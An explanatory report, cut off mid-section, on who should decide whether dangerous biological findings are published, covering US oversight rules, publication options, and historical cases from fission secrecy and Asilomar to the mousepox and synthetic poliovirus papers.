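# Who should decide whether dangerous biological findings are published?

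## What makes a biological finding dangerous, and who can stop its publication

Some biological research yields results that could help people cause disease as well as prevent it. Suppose virologists want to learn whether an animal virus might start a pandemic on its own, and they show that they can make it spread more easily between mammals. If they publish the result, health agencies could use it to decide which strains to watch for, but somebody else could use it to make the virus. In practice, the scientists who made such findings have usually decided with a journal's editor whether to publish them and in what form. Two papers on bird flu led to an international dispute over almost exactly this kind of case in 2011 and 2012.

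### The terms

*Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2017) reports that "dual use" used to mean research with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the standard example. In biology the term covers nearly all research, since knowing how a microbe causes disease helps people both treat the disease and spread it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government but cannot forbid anything, therefore defined a small subset called "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

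Whether a finding counts as dangerous depends mostly on whether it could be "directly" misused. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined "directly" as "with no, or only minor, modification" of the result. It also required that people with relevant scientific expertise would expect such a result with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible in theory but very unlikely. The test therefore already depends on what scientists in the field expect. The government has since replaced that policy, but its successor contains no newer definition of the term.

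Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is ordinary laboratory work. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes how a routine term in molecular biology became a catchall that also covers attempts to make a pathogen more dangerous. The dispute is about those attempts. The current US rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), call them "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition lists seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and the return of an extinct agent, and adds that the work could have serious consequences for society.

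The labels "gain-of-function" and "dual-use research of concern" overlap, but the first describes what an experiment does to an organism, while the second describes what somebody could do with the result. In 2005, for example, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu published a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply. They altered no organism, but US health officials still worried about the paper.

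Biosafety is protection against accidental release, such as a laboratory worker carrying an infection home. Biosecurity is protection against theft and deliberate misuse, and the current official definition extends it to information. Whether to publish is mostly a biosecurity question, because the team has already run the risk of an accident by the time it has a manuscript. But publication also affects biosafety, since every laboratory that repeats the work from the published methods runs that risk again.

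An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and his paper *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several forms. The exact details of the altered virus would be a data hazard. The news that such a virus is possible would be an idea hazard, because a capable reader who knows it works can try to find out how. An editor can cut the data from a paper, but the idea usually remains in the title. Publicity could create an attention hazard, even if every fact were already in print, by singling out one promising route from the many open to someone planning harm. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having. *Information Hazards* catalogues possible harms but does not try to estimate how common they are or how they compare with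 the benefits of openness.

### From idea to print

Many people can learn of a finding before a journal editor decides whether to publish it. The NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* lists colleagues who read a draft grant application, the audience at a departmental seminar, visiting scientists in training, and anyone who looks at the project description on a university web page. The details of the path to publication differ between countries. The steps described below are the American ones, which matter beyond the United States because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

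A researcher can drop a project without asking anyone while it is still only an idea. Under the 2026 rules, a researcher who wants federal money must attest in writing whether the proposed work meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so the researcher makes the first formal judgement. A new independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

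The funder, who comes in at the grant application, has more power than anyone later on, because refusing the money can prevent the finding as well as the paper. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might become such research, the independent body reviews the plans and sends the agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days. A funder can also set conditions on how the team communicates its results. The large gap is in private funding, because the policy strongly encourages companies and institutes that take no federal funds to follow similar procedures but does not require it. Those that decline may find it harder to get federal money or contracts later. A university that takes federal funds must report such work to its main federal funder even when somebody else pays for it.

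Next, a local committee reviews the work. The US Government requires institutions proposing such work to set up a committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. Together with the researcher, the committee weighs risks against benefits, writes a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous, and checks the plan every year. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create these committees. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Most research institutions also have older biosafety committees, which apply NIH guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August, NIH proposed extending those guidelines to all biohazards in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

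It is unclear whether local staff can do the job. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the 2024 policy. Participants found its language so vague that two institutions could apply it differently, and one said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers had invited the participants, and the policy is no longer in force, so the complaints may not apply to the current rules. Gillum and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements, a problem that rewriting a definition would not solve.

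The team's experiment may then produce unexpected results. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must halt it and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This can prevent further experiments, but the students and technicians who were present already know what happened in the last one.

Conference talks and posters get little formal review, though the speaker, a supervisor or the organisers can hold one back if they think to do so. In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink warned that substantial information may have spread through meetings and informal contacts before anyone submits a manuscript. Preprints, which are manuscripts posted on a public server before peer review, have since made such early spread easier. The server's operators can decline a preprint or take it down, but they can't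 delete copies that readers have already saved.

A journal editor can reject a paper, ask for cuts or seek security advice, but an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal. The government only suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous manuscripts. Journals very rarely reject papers on these grounds. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies committee about six papers from 2015 and 2016 that had needed a technical assessment, and the journal rejected none of them for risk. The American Society for Microbiology reported that 0.04% of the manuscripts sent to nine of its journals each year mention one of the agents on the government's list of concern, and that the share rejected solely for this reason was 0%. These figures could mean that journals receive hardly any dangerous papers, or that editors fail to recognise them. The virologist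 Michael Imperiale told the committee that neither reviewers nor editors have the right training. Nobody collects the numbers across journals, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

The US government mostly cannot forbid publication. A Reagan-era directive, NSDD-189, rules out restrictions on reporting federally funded research unless the government has classified it or a statute provides otherwise. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, wrote in 2005 that officials can advise but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" because they find it sensitive. Export controls also work badly for this purpose, as the lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin explained to the committee. They do not cover release inside the United States to US citizens, and under one of the two main sets of rules, a researcher's choice to publish unrestricted work can itself lift the control. Extending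 export controls to privately generated results would invite a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The press comes last. Journals often send proofs to reporters under embargo, which means the reporters agree to hold the story until a set date. Reporters already had the milk paper when a US health official asked for a delay. The journal extended the embargo, its representatives met with the government, and it then published the article as originally accepted.

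Stopping gets harder along this path because more people have to agree to it. At the beginning only one person does, but by the end everyone with a copy must agree, and no one has a list of them. The researchers also have more to lose after years of work. Because their careers depend on publications, the National Academies committee saw "a strong disincentive" to restrict anything at that stage. Late suppression has another drawback of the kind Bostrom described, because withdrawing a paper that people have already heard about draws attention to it.

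### The choices for a finished result

An editor or author with a finished result has options between publishing it in full and withholding it. The NSABB sorted these options by content, timing and distribution, and wanted any restriction to be "the rare exception rather than the rule".

Full publication lets other scientists check the result and build on it, and gives vaccine designers and disease trackers all the details at once. It also makes those details permanently available to everyone else. Authors can explain their safety measures and the public benefit in the paper, which may reassure readers but does not hinder misuse.

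Delay holds the paper back until an agreed condition is met, such as a treatment becoming available. If the delay has no defined end, it is hard to tell from a ban. Imperiale favoured slowing access to dangerous information for a time over making it free to all immediately. But another group may publish the same finding in the meantime, and Campbell feared that uncertainty about publication and credit would put young scientists off the field.

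Redaction means publishing a paper without the details needed to repeat the work. It reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. It also keeps other scientists from testing or extending the result, because they cannot see the methods.

Restricted access is meant to repair that damage by giving the removed details only to vetted people who need them. In 2012 *Nature* decided against adopting either restricted access or redaction as a general policy. Campbell's reasons were largely practical, including the questions of who would hold the data, who would choose the readers, and how a university would keep the details secret. Scientists who accept limits on communicating their results may also lose the exemption that keeps fundamental research outside export controls, so a cautious author can end up with more legal trouble than one who publishes everything.

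Classification makes the information an official secret, and it is the only option that reliably stops an author who wants to publish. It also shuts out most university scientists and foreign health agencies, including people who would have worked on a defence. It comes too late if colleagues abroad already have the draft.

Silence means the team never publishes, and perhaps tells only those who must act on the finding. Of the team's own options, only silence withholds the idea as well as the data, and it works only while very few people know. But those who could have fixed a weakness may never hear of it, and no outsider can tell whether the team judged well.

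### Insularity

Critics of the usual practice object that the people choosing among these options are too insular, because they share the same training, incentives and colleagues and judge the risk without those who bear it. Critics question whether these people know enough, whether their interests bias them, and whether they have the right to decide for others. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Whether the criticism is fair, and whether outsiders would do better, is disputed.

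The knowledge needed to judge a finding's danger is divided between scientists and security specialists. A virologist can say what a finding shows and roughly how hard it would be to repeat. Intelligence and security specialists are the ones to ask whether anyone hostile wants it and has the people and equipment to use it, but they may not know either. In *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017), Gronvall observed that it is hard to predict misuse "without extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors". The Stanford biologist Tim Stearns told the National Academies committee that a scientist can work at a very high level with essentially no engagement with the subject. His evidence was anecdotal, drawn from his own department, but another speaker cited a 2008 paper that also found that few scientists had thought about the dual-use potential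 of research. Security officials, in turn, may not see why vaccine researchers need a particular result.

Authors and journals also have an interest in the outcome, because authors need papers to get jobs and grants, and journals want striking ones. This can bias their judgement even when nobody acts in bad faith. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, described how natural enthusiasm for a piece of work can lead people to overestimate its benefits, while a lack of specific information about adversaries leads them to discount its risks. They thought the effect might be weaker at laboratories like theirs, where most researchers can see fuller details of the threats. Security officials have interests of their own, since they are unlikely to be blamed if withholding a paper prevents a cure from being found.

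The last part is the right to impose the risk. If someone built the team's virus from the published paper, most of the people who fell ill would be strangers to the team, and many would live in countries that had no say in the research. A judge with perfect knowledge and no stake in the outcome could still lack the authority to take that risk for them. The US Government's 2026 rules do more to address knowledge and impartiality than this right. They call for specialists in biosecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health to join the biologists on the independent review body, and they require that members have no conflicts of interest. But they reserve no place there for a lay member, meaning someone who is neither a scientist in the field nor a security official, and they only encourage institutions to put local residents on their own committees. Officials of an elected government arguably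 act for the public that elects it, but not for people in other countries.

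## 1939 to 1985: physicists, the Asilomar meeting and a citizens' board in Cambridge

Physicists had to decide whether to publish dangerous results more than thirty years before biologists did. In January 1939 they learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. If each split also released neutrons that split other nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might be used to generate power or to make a bomb that could destroy a city. Over the next year and a half, a few physicists tried to keep their findings secret from Nazi Germany.

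### Fission and the journals

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job or home, started the effort. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had suggested as early as 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

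Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed keeping fission research secret. Both men thought they were being cautious, which for Fermi meant playing down a chain reaction he thought unlikely. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he "thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen" and to take precautions.

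On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned of bombs and said he might cable later if the Americans agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on the same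 problem promised their support.

Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart, who used the group's papers and later interviews, found several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They did not expect papers circulating in four countries to stay out of Germany. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced their result, so the secret seemed to be out. The official US history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical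 Review*, but the French cable mentions the news service.

The French then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. A single refusal had ended the plan for everyone. Philosophers now call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Joliot-Curie's group were optimistic about the bomb, but they also doubted that secrecy would work, and they may have been right to doubt it.

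The war stopped some of the publication that Szilard had been unable to stop. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, recalls in a recording included in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that his group and Fermi's had worked in "a kind of collaboration by publication" until about September 1939. After that, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld their fission papers, while those in the neutral United States mostly continued to publish. When Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they felt it necessary.

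Szilard held back his own paper and persuaded others to do the same. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon could serve in a reactor, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side and Fermi did not publish it. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but it is the best evidence from the episode that withholding a single measurement can matter.

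In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, check papers for all American journals. Editors sent him fission manuscripts they had doubts about. He circulated these to a subcommittee of six, including himself, and told the editors its decision. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful" and "purely voluntary". Weart adds that the government took no part, although one of the six, Lyman Briggs, also chaired the government's uranium committee.

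To address the worry about credit, Breit planned to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. But the German advance through France probably did more to persuade people. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The system also depended on authors and editors recognising a sensitive paper. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step on the route to plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, because they had not realised their work was related to fission.

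In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals and noticed that papers on fission had stopped and that the best-known names in the field had disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were secretly building a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Bostrom later warned that secrecy could backfire in this way. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the work there, so Flerov's letter was not the only warning.

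### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists faced a different problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger biologist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after asking other colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of what followed. Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH in 1975 and ran it through the dispute, so he was hardly neutral, but he worked from the conference tapes and interviewed participants.

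Worry spread after participants at a 1973 conference heard that the joining technique worked well, and they wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a study. The Academy turned to Berg, who chose six colleagues and met them for one day in April 1974. In July their committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

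The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg collected suggestions but made the final decision on whom to invite. He invited about 90 Americans and about 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later regretted that no ecologists with a global view had come.

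David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the meeting by saying that participants were there to decide which experiments scientists should do and under what precautions. He excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which he considered separate questions. So the organisers knew about deliberate misuse but chose to limit the discussion to biosafety.

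Asilomar therefore restricted experiments but not publication. A few months before the meeting, the bacteriologist Roy Curtiss, one of the strongest supporters of the pause, had sent biologists around the world hundreds of copies of a sixteen-page memorandum describing the conditions under which he thought a common laboratory bacterium might become hazardous. This was a sensible way to guard against accidents. Someone worried about misuse might have hesitated to send it, but Fredrickson records no objection on those grounds.

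The meeting's central idea was to match containment to risk. Working groups sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed, and the more dangerous ones needed stricter laboratories. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, championed a second kind of protection, biological containment, which uses weakened bacteria or viruses that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that for some experiments no available precautions were good enough.

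The rankings were partly guesswork, because the restrictions covered many of the experiments that could have settled how dangerous the work was. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood its instructions and wrote its first report, two pages long, after arriving at the meeting. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted no such experiments until safer carriers for the DNA existed, and the group later moved some way towards his position. When another group proposed detailed rules for bacteria, a British specialist in epidemics asked for a show of hands from members who had worked with organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted that they had too little experience. The expertise was narrow even within biology, since the people who invented the technique often knew little about infectious disease.

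On the third evening, the lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined "to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning a large majority of the participants agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards. After the lunch bell, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted fewer restrictions.

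A new NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In June 1976 NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* replaced these rules with stricter ones.

The main criticism of Asilomar, that scientists made public policy among themselves, began before the meeting had ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Half a century later, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described how some people still call Asilomar alarmist, while others call it a technocratic exercise in which experts wrote their own rules to avoid government ones.

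Defenders reply that the pause held and that the feared epidemics never came. Scientists in a competitive field gave up work they badly wanted to do, before anyone had been hurt and without a law forcing them to. That was an achievement, and lawyers at the meeting praised it as a public service. The absence of harm is weaker evidence, because it may mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. By 1977 specialists had largely dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain could turn into a dangerous germ. Fredrickson, who admired the meeting, thought people should judge it without counting the absence of disasters or the later benefits, because the participants could not have known about either.

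The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 treated the 1975 agenda as too narrow. They invited non-scientists as well as scientists, and put pathogen research and biological weapons on the programme.

### The Cambridge board

While NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard University planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was to be a P3 laboratory on the guidelines' scale from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local paper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a newspaper story about the quarrel reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years over parking and land.

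Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room, including him, were laypeople. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, though later accounts often describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work.

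The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose city residents with no stake in the research and explained why in a letter to the councillors, in the records of the City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also decided against a panel of biologists because the scientists themselves disagreed and he doubted that he could find any without a settled view.

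Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, listed all nine. The city's health commissioner was the first chairman. The others were:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun on the staff of a hospital board
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
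- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- John Brusch, a physician who specialised in infectious diseases
- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

None of them did research with recombinant DNA, so this report counts them all as lay members, though Brusch and the commissioner knew a good deal about medicine. Not all of them were new to the dispute. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

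The board could hire consultants with the city manager's approval and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports. Its members met twice a week for four months and, according to Cambridge Day, worked like a jury, hearing both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. By the end, the board had eight members and Hayes chaired it.

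In January 1977 the board announced a unanimous decision to let the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, with safeguards somewhat stricter than NIH's. Much like the Asilomar organisers, the members set aside the wider philosophical issues of genetic engineering as beyond their task. But they insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not be made within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They also thought their distance from science had helped, because they never had to worry about a university losing grants or researchers. Prominent scientists on both sides of the dispute praised their work.

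On 7 February the council turned nearly all of the recommendations into law. Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported, and when that failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, which the federal rules did not reach. It required:

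- a safety manual and training for all laboratory staff
- specially weakened organisms for all P3 work
- tests of whether the new organisms resisted common antibiotics
- monitoring of laboratory workers, and a report to the city on any unusual illness among them
- at least one community representative, approved by the city, on each institution's safety committee

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their premises. It also banned any experiment that needed more than P3 containment with weakened organisms.

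Regulation slowed research in Cambridge. Experiments requiring stricter containment had stopped for about seven months, and Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade work that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. But the exodus some had predicted did not happen. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, despite looser rules in neighbouring towns. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers reasoned that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with similar rules by 2024. He argues that local regulation helped the industry by providing predictability, although the universities and the promise of tax revenue clearly helped too.

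The Cambridge board is good evidence that laypeople can master a technical dispute, given time and access to witnesses, and that they will not necessarily choose a ban. People who propose giving the public a seat on review bodies still cite it for this reason. It is less useful as a model for decisions about publication. The board examined a building in its own city and could hear all its evidence in public, and the people who might fall ill lived nearby and elected the council. Readers of a dangerous paper may be anywhere, and board members would have to learn its findings before deciding whether to keep them secret.

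### Classified or free

Cryptographers, who study codes, did let outsiders read their papers before publication. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish strong new methods of encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign governments would learn from them. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might break export law, and many researchers took this as a threat. After several public disputes, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group to find a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA. The agency could ask for changes, but authors and journals could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary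 restraint was unnecessary and harmful.

The procedure resembled Breit's, except that security specialists read the papers. They knew far more than any professor about what an adversary could do with a result. But the agency also had an interest in keeping other people's codes weak, and it could not always explain an objection without revealing a secret, so an author often had to take the objection on trust.

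By then officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open American research, and not only from work on codes. They wanted tighter control. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel concluded in 1982 that very little of what the Soviet Union gained came from universities, and that the country would be safer staying ahead through fast, open research than trying to keep its results secret.

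The Corson panel wanted most university research to be free of restrictions and a small part to be classified. It left a narrow grey area between the two for work that met all four of the following conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between the science and its use. It had to have direct military applications, or to involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. The panel suggested mild measures for such work, such as letting the funding agency comment on a manuscript but not order changes.

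These conditions suited a contest between two states over electronics and weapons. A finding about a disease could easily fail the last condition, because laboratories in many countries do similar work, and the third did not cover terrorist groups. Even so, Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman later told the National Academies committee that some life-science research belongs in such a grey area and might need restriction. That restriction could include an author's own decision to withhold the work.

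President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, of September 1985, covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify such work before they fund it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) describes the choice as open publication or classification, "and nothing in between". The lack of a middle option later left US officials with little legal basis for asking journals to redact a paper.

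Imperiale has also pointed out that the directive dates from a time when the United States had a large technological lead over its adversaries, which it has since lost. Others at the same workshop drew the opposite lesson, arguing that American secrecy achieves less if foreign laboratories can publish the same results. NSDD-189 restricts agencies but places no duty on scientists, so a biologist with an unclassified but dangerous result could still withhold it, as Szilard had, or publish it, as Joliot-Curie had.

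## 2001 to 2010: journal editors and researchers judge for themselves

The biologists at Asilomar had worried about accidents. Between early 2001 and the summer of 2002, two papers and a series of letters containing anthrax made politicians and journalists worry about published information too. Scientists and journals responded with a system in which editors and researchers judged the danger for themselves. That system changed little before the bird flu papers of 2011.

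### The mousepox paper

Ron Jackson of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Ian Ramshaw of the Australian National University were trying to control plagues of mice by turning the mousepox virus into an infectious contraceptive. To their surprise, one altered version killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not harm people, but smallpox is a close relative. Some readers of the resulting paper feared that terrorists could use it to make a smallpox virus that would overcome vaccination.

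The two men had consulted quite a few people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, a biosafety committee at CSIRO and a government committee on genetic engineering had both reviewed the plan. The researchers had told them that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, and Jackson recalls that neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. After getting the result, he and Ramshaw asked colleagues and two authorities on smallpox, Frank Fenner and Donald Henderson, who saw no reason to suppress it. The head of CSIRO also contacted the Australian government. Nowak adds in *Killer virus*, a *New Scientist* article, that the researchers consulted the Department of Defence before submitting the paper.

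The government did not object, because it found no breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons. This was a weak test, since the treaty allows work with a peaceful purpose, and this work was for pest control. But officials also had a better reason not to object. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, they worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen.

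The journal did less than the researchers to consider the risk of misuse. The researchers sent the manuscript to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000, and the journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse before the paper appeared in February 2001. After the outcry, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision to publish and concluded that it had been right.

The National Research Council committee that wrote *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) agreed. It argued that specialists could have predicted the result from earlier papers, that the techniques were already published, and that the warning would help others prepare treatments. The committee also praised the decision as one made by informed scientists with "no vested interest in the work". That description fits Fenner and Henderson better than the colleagues at the pest-control research centre whom the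 authors had also consulted.

Jackson told Nowak that he and Ramshaw wanted to warn the public and make other scientists careful. They got more publicity than they wanted after Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else. Jackson thought the magazine's article sensationalised it. This was an example of what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, which is hard to avoid when the purpose of publishing is to warn people. Henderson, who had seen no reason to hold the paper back, told Nowak that open journals regularly published what amounted to blueprints for more harmful microbes. He could not "figure out how we are going to deal with this".

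### The anthrax letters and the synthetic poliovirus

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to US senators and news organisations. As *Dual-use decision making* recounts, the letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. They also revived press interest in the mousepox paper, which had no connection to the attack.

The letters damaged trust in biologists too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, written five years later, mentions official statements that the attacker was probably a microbiologist working in the United States. Congress meanwhile funded far more research on dangerous microbes, and NIH's biodefence research budget rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002. So laboratories were likely to produce more worrying findings just as politicians became less willing to let scientists decide how to handle them.

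In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported in *Science* that they had built infectious poliovirus from chemicals, without starting from a live virus. They had talked informally with colleagues but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 2.0*, neither sought nor received outside review until it was time to publish. The editors of *Science* defended the paper by pointing to independent peer review, though peer reviewers mainly check whether a result is sound, not whether someone could misuse it. The editors left out a longer discussion of the implications, partly for lack of space. Wimmer thought an explanation for lay readers would have made the press coverage more balanced.

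The geneticist Craig Venter told the *New York Times* that making a human pathogen in this way was "irresponsible", the Acronym Institute reported at the time. When Venter's group later synthesised a virus that infects only bacteria, they wrote in their paper that they had commissioned an independent ethics review before attempting anything larger.

Many virologists thought the poliovirus work was neither new nor dangerous. Researchers had shown the underlying principle in 1981, and the National Research Council committee considered the method laborious and of no advantage to a terrorist. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the poliovirus paper still changed the policy debate because it showed that someone could reconstruct a virus without a sample of it. Governments had relied on guarding samples, which is less useful if information is enough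 to make the virus.

Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising *Science* for publishing the paper. It called on journals to show restraint and asked the executive branch to re-examine its rules on classifying federally funded research. The House did not pass it, but editors could see that Congress might act if journals did not.

A third disputed paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in 2002. Ariella Rosengard and colleagues had compared how the smallpox virus and the virus used in its vaccine resist the human immune system. *PNAS* printed the paper with a commentary that concluded the benefits far outweighed the risk of misuse.

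### The editors' statement of 2003

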